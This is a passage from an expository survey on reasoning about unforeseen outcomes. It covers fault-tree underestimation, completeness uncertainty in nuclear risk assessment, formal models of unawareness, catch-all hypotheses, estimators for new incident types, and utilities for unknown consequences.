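The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and sixteen saw the first pruned tree. The figure for "all other problems" was 6.0 with the full tree and 21.5 with the pruned tree, when it should have reached 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, but 41 per cent of the missing share moved to "all other problems", compared with 16 per cent among the students who saw the same tree. With so few mechanics, the difference could be partly chance.

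The amount of detail in the designer's description of a branch made little difference. People who saw only a branch's name could estimate fairly accurately how much trouble it would seem to cause when fully described. But people attributed about 30 per cent more failures to the same set of problems when it was split into two branches, an increase one would expect from the experiments on partition dependence.

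### Why "all other problems" gets too little

Researchers have offered several explanations for why people underestimate causes that a fault tree leaves out. One is availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. "Ignition system" reminds them of worn spark plugs, but "all other problems" brings few examples to mind. Another is ambiguity, since some causes fit more than one branch. Someone who thinks of a corroded cable may file it under "battery" if the tree has no branch for the starting system. A third is that people assume a competent designer would have listed every important cause, which makes a low estimate for the rest reasonable.

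*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested these three explanations. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and in separate tasks they watched people think up causes and sort causes into branches. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity adds to the error when the designer cannot remove it. People had clear expectations about what a credible tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the shortfall. This counts against the most charitable reading of the 1978 experiment, that the students sensibly trusted an expert.

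Fox and Clemen explain partition dependence by proposing that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. This also predicts a shortfall, because removing three of seven branches raises the equal share of "all other problems" only from 1/7 to 1/4, but the predicted shortfall is smaller than the students'. Suppose each answer is a weighted average of belief and an equal share, as in Clemen and Ulu's formula. The students gave mischief only 5.1 delays in the full tree, so the weight on equal shares can't have been above 36 per cent. Even at that weight, they would have given "all other problems" about 35 delays in the first pruned tree, but they gave 14.

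In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than people who knew less, but they still gave too small a share to the missing causes. In the second, people had to think up either a few or many reasons for failure. Those who had to produce many gave "all other problems" a lower share, apparently because they found the task hard and took the difficulty as a sign that such causes were rare. In two further experiments, people with little knowledge judged by how easy recall felt, while people with more knowledge judged by what they recalled.

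Asking "what else could go wrong?" may help experts but mislead novices. A novice who struggles to name a tenth cause may conclude that the list is nearly complete, when she has only run out of causes she knows.

### Completeness in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers use fault trees in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates the chance of a serious accident from the chances of the events that could lead to it. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave such estimates with margins of error. In 1976 the nuclear critic John Holdren argued that nobody could support estimates as small as one in ten thousand per reactor per year, because a serious error in the analysis was far more likely than the accident it described. A review committee said in 1978 that the study's margins were certainly too narrow, but it could not say by how much.

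The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now treats incompleteness as a separate kind of uncertainty. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017) distinguishes three kinds. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in a model, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent something the analyst has included. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analyst has left out. In a draft, the NRC defined this third kind to cover both phenomena that nobody has recognised and known factors that analysts have no agreed method for including.

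An engineer can make a rough allowance for a known factor, but not for a phenomenon that nobody has recognised. The NRC's guidance therefore supplements the calculation with a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action once a decision has taken effect. This helps if the phenomenon produces some warning signs before it does serious harm.

The accident record is a weak check on forecasts of rare events. Suppose a probabilistic risk assessment puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and 100 reactors run for 30 years. The chance of no accident is 74 per cent if the estimate is right, and 22 per cent if missing causes make the true rate five times as high. Thirty years without an accident would therefore be little evidence that the list of causes was complete.

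An accident also does not settle whether an analysis left something out. Slovic and colleagues observe that after Three Mile Island, some people thought the accident proved that a catastrophic meltdown could happen, while others thought it confirmed that the safety systems worked. Even if many more accidents occur than forecast, the reason could be that the analyst omitted a cause or set the probability of a listed cause too low.

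The record is more useful for more frequent failures because it includes failures from every cause, even those nobody had listed. Slovic and colleagues reported in 1980 that about 1 new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled. Yet engineers did not usually calculate a probability of failure for new dams. Before the Teton Dam collapsed in 1976, its engineers were certain that they had solved the many problems that arose during construction.

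### Why one list of states cannot show what its user is unaware of

Economists found that unawareness is hard even to represent in their usual models. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, point out that Savage's theory assumes that the chooser knows every relevant state. Many later theories replaced his single probability distribution with a set of distributions but kept the complete list of states, so they cannot represent a state the chooser hasn't thought of.

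The usual model has a set Ω of all states, and an event is a set of states. For example, the event "the gas leaks" is the set of states in which it leaks. K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows that the event E has happened, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E. ¬E ("not E") is the set of all states outside E.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked what conditions U should meet. In one of their examples, someone is having a house built and has not foreseen that city regulations will forbid the driveway where he wants it. They proposed three conditions:

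- **Plausibility:** if he is unaware of E, he does not know E, and he does not know that he does not know it.
- **KU introspection:** he never knows that he is unaware of E. He may know that he is unaware of something, but not which event it is.
- **AU introspection:** if he is unaware of E, he is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Models of knowledge usually add necessitation, the condition that a person knows whatever is true in every state, or K(Ω) = Ω. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, shows in one line that the four conditions together rule out unawareness. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∅ is the empty set:

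U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The first step follows from AU introspection, and the second follows from plausibility applied to the event U(E). By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. By necessitation, he knows Ω in every state, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. U(E) is therefore empty, and he is aware of everything.

In every state of the example, the man does not know that he is unaware of the regulations. In the model, he knows whatever is true in every state, so he knows this fact about the regulations. But a person who has never thought of the regulations could not know it.

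Weakening necessitation does not help much. Dekel and colleagues required only that a person who is aware of an event knows trivial truths about it, such as that it either happens or does not. They proved that someone who is unaware of even one event is then unaware of every event and knows nothing.

Some economists had hoped to represent unawareness as a failure to notice signals. In an example based on Sherlock Holmes, a dog barks if a man breaks in and a cat howls if a dog does. On a quiet night Watson does not realize what the silence means and still thinks either intruder is possible. He does not know that a man has broken in, and does not know that he does not know it, so he seems unaware of that possibility. But if unawareness means not knowing, not knowing that one does not know, and so on at every level, then in this model he is aware that he is unaware of it, which AU introspection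 forbids.

Dekel and colleagues trace the difficulty to two assumptions. The first is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second is that if two statements are true in exactly the same states, a person who knows one knows the other. Under these assumptions, a state is both the analyst's description of the world and the person's own, but the man's own descriptions should not mention the regulations.

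Some researchers dispute that a single set of states must fail. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2015) object that the proof needs the conditions to hold in every state, including states that the analyst adds only to describe what somebody thinks. They construct a three-state model in which the conditions hold in the one state that represents a real situation, and the person there is unaware of something. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) also keeps the usual model but revises necessitation.

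Fritz and Lederman then prove an impossibility result whose conditions need to hold only in the real state. The conditions are that a person aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that a person aware of "p and q" is aware of both. In a standard model, a person who meets these conditions and is aware of anything is aware of everything. Fritz and Lederman reply that the condition on "p and q" does not hold for every kind of awareness, and they distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. The condition is hard to give up for an outcome missing from a decision table, because an engineer who could think of "the gas leaks and the ozone layer thins" could surely think of the ozone layer thinning.

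### Several sets of states

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) solves the problem with several sets of states, called state spaces, which differ in how much they describe. In the refrigerant example, the richest space has four states, each specifying whether the gas leaks and whether the ozone layer thins. A poorer space has two states, "leak" and "no leak". Another describes only the ozone layer, and the poorest has a single state that describes neither. A rule called a projection connects each state to its poorer versions by removing the details they leave out, so "leak, ozone loss" becomes "leak" in the space that describes only the gas.

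An engineer's world in 1930 is described by the richest space, but every state she considers possible is in the space with only "leak" and "no leak". In those states, "the ozone layer thins" is neither true nor false.

This removes the contradiction because the negation of an event now contains only states that can express the event. There is still no state in which she knows she is unaware of ozone loss. But the negation of that impossible event now contains only the states that can describe the ozone layer, instead of every state in the model. None of the states she considers possible is among them, so she does not know the negation, and the proof cannot continue. She can be unaware of ozone loss and still know whether her refrigerator leaks, while all three conditions and the weaker version of necessitation hold.

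The full collection of spaces is the analyst's model. According to Schipper, it contains the model of each person it describes, made up of the spaces that person can express. The engineer could not use the richest space to find out what she was missing, because she would need the idea of ozone loss to draw it.

The method can also describe people who are unaware of different things. Schipper gives the example of a firm worth $100 a share. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the value by $20, and a buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. The owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows that the owner is unaware of the innovation. The owner's table has values of $80 and $100, and the buyer's has $100 and $120. At a price of $100, the owner sees no way to lose by selling, and the buyer sees no way to lose by buying.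 Someone aware of both possibilities would see that a share could be worth as little as $80 or as much as $120, so either of them could lose.

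## Setting aside probability for unlisted outcomes

Neither the firm's owner nor its buyer could see the value missing from their own table, but either could have suspected that the table was incomplete. Someone who adds a catch-all for that reason has to decide how probable it is, even though most of what she knows is about the possibilities she has already named.

### Shimony's catch-all hypothesis

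The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the catch-all in *Scientific Inference* (1970) as the hypothesis that none of the theories scientists have seriously proposed is true. Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, summarises the case for it. Some serious proposals have succeeded, so none should start with a probability of zero. But research is hard, and scientists have often had to choose among theories before anyone had thought of the one that eventually won. The named theories should therefore start with fairly low probabilities and the catch-all with a fairly high one, though Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) places his demand for open-mindedness in a tradition, dating from the 1960s, of judging starting probabilities by the beliefs they lead to later.

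The difficulty appears when evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence E. With two named hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and a catch-all C, it is:

P(H₁ given E) = P(H₁) × P(E given H₁) / [P(H₁) × P(E given H₁) + P(H₂) × P(E given H₂) + P(C) × P(E given C)]

The last term contains P(E given C), the probability of the evidence if something else is true.

The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn give the example of a food inspector testing dishes for salmonella. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected in a kitchen that takes the required precautions, and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or 1 in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she considers only these two hypotheses and starts with equal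 probabilities, she becomes practically certain that the kitchen is careless.

Suppose she starts with illustrative probabilities of 0.1 for the catch-all and 0.45 for each named hypothesis. The result depends on how probable five positives would be under the catch-all, which she cannot determine from what she knows. If that probability is 0.0001, the probability of a careless kitchen is 94 per cent. If it is 0.5, the probability of a careless kitchen is 0.3 per cent.

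Salmon considers the missing number impossible to estimate, because the catch-all includes every theory that nobody has yet thought of. To say how well those theories predict the evidence, one would have to guess the future history of science. He recommends comparing named hypotheses with each other instead. Dividing Bayes' theorem for H₁ by Bayes' theorem for H₂ cancels the denominator, and the catch-all with it:

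P(H₁ given E) / P(H₂ given E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E given H₁) / P(E given H₂)]

A careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, whatever the inspector assumes about the catch-all.

But a theory can be far ahead of its rival and still be wrong. In the nineteenth century, the theory that light is a wave explained much more than the theory that it is a stream of particles. Yet David Brewster had found that some gases block light of very precise colours, leaving dark lines in the spectrum, and neither theory could explain them. The explanation came from the physics of atoms, which helped to overthrow both classical theories. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong at that point. A physicist who calculated only the ratio between the two theories would not have seen this.

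Ratios between the probabilities of the named hypotheses are enough for a decision only if the options do equally well when all those hypotheses are false. The inspector's odds of 3.2 million to one favour closing the restaurant. But if her test strips were contaminated, closing it could punish a careful owner, so she needs to know how probable "something else" has become.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

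Wenmackers and Romeijn developed Shimony's idea into open-minded Bayesianism, which has two versions. In the "vocal" version, the inspector writes τ for the catch-all's starting probability, multiplies all her other starting probabilities by 1 − τ, and assigns no number to τ or P(E given C). These unknowns appear in every probability she calculates, but cancel when she compares two named hypotheses. In the "silent" version, she states each probability on the condition that one of the named hypotheses is true, and does not mention the catch-all.

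They recommend staying silent until a new hypothesis turns up and speaking up at that point. Five positives out of five are surprising even for a careless kitchen, and might make the inspector think of contaminated strips. That hypothesis makes the result certain. If she gives all three hypotheses equal starting probabilities in retrospect, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as carelessness. (How she should take probability out of the catch-all after such a discovery is a separate dispute.)

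One complaint is that the inspector never commits herself, since all her beliefs are conditional. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this, and hold that a person who wants to leave room for new theories can have only conditional beliefs about the ones she has. The meaning of her numbers is then clear, but she still can't say how likely it is that closing the restaurant is a mistake.

Their catch-all is also limited to unknown explanations for a known set of possible observations, in this case every sequence of positive and negative tests. It excludes observations that the inspector has never imagined, a more radical kind of change that they leave for later work. Statisticians have studied this problem for longer, mostly as a question about animals.

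### Counting the types seen once

A naturalist recording species in unfamiliar country wants to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a species she has not seen. Similarly, a safety officer wants to know how likely the next incident is to be of a new type. Suppose a chemical works has records of 200 incidents, which the officer has sorted into 30 types, 12 of which have occurred only once.

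The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. Cohen and Sackrowitz (1990), in *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes*, study it as an estimate of the probability of a new species. For the chemical works, the estimate is 12/200, or 6 per cent.

This is reasonable because it matches how often an incident would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. An incident would have been new only if it was the sole incident of its type. That is true of 12 of the 200 incidents, or 6 per cent.

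Turing noticed during the Second World War that the number of types that have occurred once, twice and so on matters even for estimating the probability of a single type. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, illustrates this with a die that is biased towards one unknown face, while the other five faces are equally likely. In 100 throws, one face comes up 20 times. If each of the others came up 16 times, the first is probably the favoured face, and its estimated probability is 0.20. If another face came up 40 times, that face is the favoured one, and the best estimate for the first face is the average of the remaining five, 0.12. Carnap's formula gives the first face the same probability in both cases, because it uses only that face's own count and the total number of throws.

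The estimate also depends on how the officer sorts the incidents. If she files the 12 single incidents under broader headings that already have entries, the number of types seen once drops to zero, and so does the estimate. If she describes every incident in so much detail that no two are alike, the estimate is 100 per cent. Whether the next incident counts as new depends on the partition, meaning how incidents are divided into types, and the useful partition is one in which different types call for different precautions.

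### Why De Morgan's answer is so much lower

The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a different rule in 1838. He extended Laplace's rule of succession by adding one more category, for types not yet observed. With N observations and t known types:

P(next is new) = 1/(N + t + 1)

For the chemical works this is 1/231, or 0.4 per cent. De Morgan included in t every type seen so far, while Zabell prefers to include only the types known before the observations began. If no types were known by then, the result is 1/201, or 0.5 per cent, which makes little practical difference.

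De Morgan did not explain clearly why anyone should adopt his rule, but Zabell shows that a simple process produces exactly these probabilities. An urn starts with one black ball and a ball of a different colour for each known type. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back. If it was coloured, she adds another ball of the same colour. If it was black, which represents meeting a new type, she adds a ball of a new colour. Because there is only one black ball, a new type becomes less likely as the urn fills up.

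If the black ball has weight θ instead of 1, and no types are known at the start, the rule becomes:

P(next is new) = θ/(N + θ)

P(next is a type seen n times) = n/(N + θ)

Geneticists know this model from Warren Ewens's 1972 work. Carnap's formula, (n + s/k)/(N + s), becomes the same model when the number of categories k grows without limit and s stays fixed. The probability of each known type then approaches n/(N + s), leaving s/(N + s) for types that nobody has seen. The weight θ therefore has the same role as s, the number of imaginary observations in Carnap's formula.

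The gap between 6 per cent and 0.4 per cent arises because De Morgan's rule fixes θ at 1 and ignores how varied the records are. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, gives the expected number of types after N observations:

θ/θ + θ/(θ + 1) + θ/(θ + 2) + … + θ/(θ + N − 1)

With θ = 1 and 200 observations, the expected number of types is about 6. The chemical works has had 30 types of incident, so its accidents are much more varied than De Morgan's urn would suggest. Setting θ to about 9.6 raises the expected number to 30, and the chance of a new type is then 9.6/209.6, or 4.6 per cent. This still differs from the Good–Turing estimate because an urn with θ = 9.6 would typically produce about 9 types seen once, and the works has had 12.

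A more flexible rule, due to Jim Pitman and Zabell, has a second parameter α, between 0 and 1, that lets past novelty raise the chance of more:

P(next is new) = (α × number of types so far + θ)/(N + θ)

With α = 0.2 and θ = 5.5, the expected number of types is also 30, so the number of types alone is not enough to tell which rule is right.

| Method | Chance that the next incident is of a new type |
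|---|---|
| Good–Turing | 6% |
| Two-parameter rule, α = 0.2, θ = 5.5 | 5.6% |
| Ewens, θ = 9.6 | 4.6% |
| De Morgan, no types known at the start | 0.5% |
| De Morgan, t = 30 | 0.4% |

Walley's intervals protect well against arbitrary lists but, like De Morgan's rule, they ignore how varied the records are. With s = 2, the probability of an unseen type lies between 0 and 2/202, or about 1 per cent. For the chemical works, the estimates of 4.6 to 6 per cent are more credible than any of these lower figures because they take that variety into account.

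### What the counts assume

All these methods assume that future incidents come from the same process as past ones. They treat the observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose that all 12 single incidents were among the last 20, after the works installed new equipment. Every figure in the table would stay the same, although more than half of the recent incidents were of new types. If all 12 instead happened in the first year, there may be few new types left to discover.

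The estimate is also limited to surprises of the kinds people record, and the most serious unlisted outcomes may be of other kinds. An insurer's records of refrigerator accidents in 1960, for example, would not have included damage to the ozone layer, however many accidents they covered.

### Bets on something new

Any rule that uses θ needs a reason for the value chosen. When there are few records, that value depends on personal judgment, and Schipper shows how to infer this judgment from a person's choices. A person can bet that the next object will be new, or that the fourth will be the same as the second, even though she cannot bet on a specific object she has never thought of. These bets refer to objects only by the order in which they are drawn, so she doesn't need to name them.

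Schipper assumes that she maximises expected utility and that her preferences between bets meet four conditions:

- She is indifferent between bets on histories with the same pattern of repetition. For example, "the first two objects match and the third is different" is worth as much to her as "the last two match and the first is different".
- She does not treat any possible history as certain not to happen.
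- The value of a bet on seeing a particular known object again depends only on how often it has appeared and on the number of draws.
- The value of a bet on a new object depends only on how many types have appeared and on the number of draws.

He proves that her probabilities then follow the two-parameter rule, and that anyone whose probabilities follow the rule meets the conditions. If the value of a bet on a new object depends only on the number of draws, α is zero and she follows the Ewens rule.

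In that case, θ can be worked out from a single price. After one draw, the chance that the second object will be new is θ/(1 + θ). If each extra dollar is worth the same to her, a ticket that pays $1 for a new object is worth θ/(1 + θ) dollars. Someone who values the ticket at 50 cents has a θ of 1 and agrees with De Morgan, while a value of 91 cents implies a θ of about 10, close to the value that fits the chemical works.

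An experimenter could sell such tickets without describing the unimagined object, which avoids the difficulty Roy and Zeckhauser raised about studying unawareness in a laboratory. But the tickets measure only how much novelty a person expects. Schipper says that the person's beliefs survive each discovery in his model because they are about whether new objects will appear, not what those objects will be like. The condition on histories with the same pattern also requires each draw to happen in much the same way, so a research agency that changes its methods every year has no obvious reason to accept it.

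### Learning in large worlds

In *Large Worlds* (2017), the philosopher Simon Huttegger asks whether a learning rule can be rational if the learner does not know the structure of her situation. He begins with a passage by Richard Price, the friend who published Thomas Bayes's essay. Price imagined a person newly brought into the world who sees the sun set for the first time and has no idea whether it will return. Standard models of learning assume that the learner knows more than this person does. In fictitious play, a learner counts how often each state has occurred and uses the counts to choose the best act, so she must know the states, acts and outcomes. In reinforcement learning, she repeats acts that have led to good outcomes, so she needs to know only the acts and outcomes. Huttegger looks for rules that allow for changes in the learner's concepts.

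His answer, in *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds* (2017), is that a learner can apply Bayesian methods to whatever information she has, however fragmentary. But a rule that is rational given that information may not be rational in a larger context. For example, if the chemical works officer's file contains only the number of incidents of each type, she has good reason to treat their order as irrelevant, and an Ewens-type rule suits her evidence. If she then adds dates and finds that the new types are bunched together after the equipment changed, the same rule becomes a poor choice. She could not have discovered this from the undated file, and Savage's condition for a microcosm is hard to check for the same reason.

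### The chance that the analysis is wrong

For some catastrophes there are no past cases to count, and analysts rely on a theoretical argument that the danger is tiny. The argument may itself be wrong, which was Holdren's objection to the small figures in the Reactor Safety Study. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of the catastrophe X on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is:

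P(X) = P(X given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe will happen. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the reader's total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

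One in a thousand is, if anything, a low estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

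To estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully, they ask separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed at the level of theory, since nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat. (Their example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, with the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick have since rejected.)

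Their main application is to particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the earth. One safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the risk of a disaster from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. It relied partly on the earth and the stars having survived natural collisions, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however dangerous such collisions were.

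*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. A physicist had spoken of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The first term of the formula is irrelevant when the number is that small, and a court would learn more by asking how often such estimates are wrong.

Doubt about an argument could in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues reply that when the estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also answer the objection that no analysis could be good enough by pointing out that independent arguments for the same conclusion are less likely to all fail. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term in the earlier example falls from one in a million to one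 in a billion.

The weakest point is the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. In their example it is one in a thousand. If it were one in a million, the total probability of catastrophe would be 2 in a billion, and the correction would hardly matter. The collider case shows that a safety argument can be flawed without the risk being higher than it claimed. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, the new upper limit on the risk was 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original. Finding a mistake in a safety argument is therefore weak evidence of danger unless there is an independent reason to think the danger is real.

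When the stakes are high, Ord and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who claim an activity is safe. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. For the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, but nobody had justified a higher one either. The inspector likewise had no justified figure for the probability of five positive tests under "something else".

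### A probability without contents

The counting methods avoid that number because they estimate only the chance that the next observation will be new, so they give no information about what it will be. A 6 per cent chance of a new type of incident could apply to a toy shop, where the incident may be a child stuck in a display tent, or to the chemical works, where it may be an explosion. The chooser can know the probability of the catch-all and still not know what value to give it, or whether one act makes the bad part of it more likely than another does.

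The officer may be able to improve on a bare percentage. If earlier surprises at the works were mostly minor leaks and the process has not changed, she has some reason to expect another. She lacks even this evidence for a technology with no record. Steele and Stefánsson observe that people can learn to recognise when they are likely to become aware of more possibilities, although they cannot predict what those will be.

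## Valuing acts whose consequences are partly unknown

To choose between two ways of running the plant, the officer at the chemical works needs both the probability of a new type of incident and a value for its unknown consequences. Decision theorists have proposed giving these consequences their own utility, scoring each act with a range of values, and lowering an act's score to allow for distrust of the model.

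### A utility for the unknown

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2014) assign both a probability and a utility to unknown consequences. In their example, a patient chooses between two medicines, each of which may succeed or fail. The newer one did better in tests, but it may have long-term effects that nobody has imagined. Karni and Vierø write x for "none of the above". A state specifies the result of each medicine, so the three possible results give nine states. The patient can fully describe the four states in which each medicine either succeeds or fails. In the other five, at least one medicine results in x.

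The theory infers the patient's beliefs and values from her preferences between bets, so somebody must be able to settle every bet. A bet can promise "whatever new effect turns up" only in the five states where one does, because in the other four there would be nothing to deliver. For this reason, Karni and Vierø reject the simpler plan of adding x to the outcomes in a standard model. The patient would then have to rank "x for certain", which means nothing if there is no new effect to discover. The standard model also takes its states as given, so it cannot represent the probability of a discovery.

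They impose these conditions on her preferences:

- She meets the usual requirements of expected utility theory. For example, mixing two bets with the same third bet does not change their order.
- Only the chance of each consequence in each state matters to her, however a random device produces it.
- Her ranking of consequences does not change from one state to another, although x enters the ranking only in states where something new turns up.
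- She is not indifferent between all bets.
- Her ranking of x against known consequences does not depend on what a bet pays if nothing new turns up.

Karni and Vierø prove that she meets these conditions if and only if she maximises a form of expected utility that includes x. For an act a, it is:

V(a) = the sum, over known consequences c, of P(a leads to c) × u(c), plus P(a leads to x) × u(x)

Suppose success is worth 10 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds with probability 0.7, and the patient is sure it has no unknown effects. The new one succeeds with probability 0.8, fails with probability 0.1 and leads to an unknown outcome, x, with probability 0.1. The old medicine has an expected value of 7 and the new one 8 + 0.1 × u(x), where u(x) is the value she assigns to x, so she should take the new one only if u(x) is above −10. If u(x) is −30, the new medicine's expected value is 5.

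An observer can work out both numbers from her bets. He can infer the probability from how much she values a ticket that pays a known prize if something new turns up. To find the utility, he can offer her a choice that counts only if something new turns up, between a failure and an even chance of a success or the new effect. If she is indifferent, u(x) is −10, because 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, the utility of a failure.

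A patient with a u(x) of −30 would bet on the new medicine because she thinks it more likely to succeed, but she would still take the old one. Someone who thought that success and failure were the only possibilities would take the medicine she had bet on. Karni and Vierø therefore treat this pair of choices as evidence that a person knows her list of possibilities is incomplete. They contrast their theory with a 2015 model by Grant and Quiggin, in which any act that could lead to an unfavourable surprise ranks below every act that cannot lead to any surprise. In that model, the patient would prefer a useless old medicine to an excellent new one if she feared even a very unlikely surprise from the new one.

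Both numbers come from the patient's own preferences, and u(x) reflects her fear of the unknown or her excitement about it. The theory gives no reason to prefer one value over another. A fearful patient with a u(x) of −30 and a curious one with a u(x) of 5 are equally rational, and they would take different medicines on the same evidence.

### Different unknowns for different acts

Karni and Vierø assign the unknown consequence the same utility, u(x), whichever act leads to it, so the unknown affects an act's value only through its probability. But people often expect good surprises from some acts and bad ones from others. Those who distrusted the COVID-19 vaccines feared unknown side effects, while drug companies value such effects because some turn out to be useful. Sildenafil, for example, was in trials for another condition when an unexpected effect led to its main use, as Viagra.

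*Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) shows that using a single value for unknown effects can make a sensible person look irrational. Suppose two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions and differ only in name. A woman expects any unknown effect of the first to be good and any unknown effect of the second to be bad, so she prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" would conclude that her preferences contradict each other.

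In Vierø's model, u(x) can vary with the act and the state. Suppose each vaccine keeps the woman healthy (10) with probability 0.8, leaves her sick (0) with probability 0.1, and has an unknown effect with probability 0.1. Going without a vaccine is worth 7. If she values the unknown effect at 5 for the first vaccine and −30 for the second, the vaccines are worth 8.5 and 5, which explains why she takes the first and refuses the second.

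To allow this, Vierø weakens an earlier condition, so that the woman must be indifferent between acts with the same objective description only when all their consequences are known. Vierø also offers a test for whether someone has more than one kind of unknown in mind. The observer looks for two acts whose known consequences match in every state but one, and whose consequences in that state are unknown. If the woman strictly prefers one of the acts, she must expect different things from the two unknowns. The test cannot show how many kinds she distinguishes, since any unknown of intermediate value is equivalent to some mixture of the best and the worst.

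The extra freedom makes the model harder to refute. If every treatment has some chance of an unknown effect, suitable values of u(x) can justify any ranking. An outsider can confirm that something new has happened, but cannot check whether it is the kind of surprise the woman expected.

*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) had already extended the theory with a single u(x) to decisions over many periods. A decision maker who looks far ahead would have to allow for several discoveries in each period, in every possible order. In the model, she replaces these possibilities with estimates based on what she knows now, and plans with those. A discovery may lead her to change the plan, though she still thinks it was right given what she was aware of when she made it. When Vierø applies the model to the price of an asset, both the price and people's expectations of it fluctuate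 more than they would if awareness never grew.

### Valuing the unforeseen by resemblance

These models do not use what people know about similar events. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events* (Bordley, 1993) proposes a way to use that knowledge. Bordley thinks the choice of act often matters in an unforeseen event, because the event may closely resemble a foreseen one in which some acts turn out better than others. Analysts commonly assume instead that an unforeseen event would be equally good or bad whatever the chooser did, in which case she could ignore it.

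His method describes each foreseen event by its characteristics, in order of importance. It matches an unforeseen event with the foreseen events that share as many of its most important characteristics as possible. An act's utility in the unforeseen event is the average of its utilities in the matching events. Only an unforeseen event that resembles no foreseen event gets the same utility for every act.

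Suppose a householder considering an ammonia refrigerator foresees poisoning after a leak (probability 0.15, utility −60), fire after a leak (0.05, −200) and no leak (0.7, 10). She leaves 0.1 for an unforeseen event that begins with a leak. Its utility is the average of −60 and −200, or −130, so the refrigerator's expected utility is −25. If she had ignored the unforeseen event and rescaled the other probabilities, the expected utility would have been about −13. Bordley points out that averaging is equivalent to dividing the spare probability equally among the matching foreseen events. Here, that raises the probability of poisoning to 0.2 and of fire to 0.1.

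Equal division makes the result depend on the list, as an ignorance prior does. If the householder split poisoning into two equally bad kinds, the average would rise to about −107 and the value of the refrigerator to about −23. An average also cannot fall outside the range of the utilities averaged. Someone choosing R-12 in 1930 would have assumed that an unforeseen consequence of a leak would resemble the foreseen leaks, which were neither poisonous nor flammable. She would therefore have valued damage to the ozone layer at the cost of a repair.

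### Coarse states with several possible payoffs

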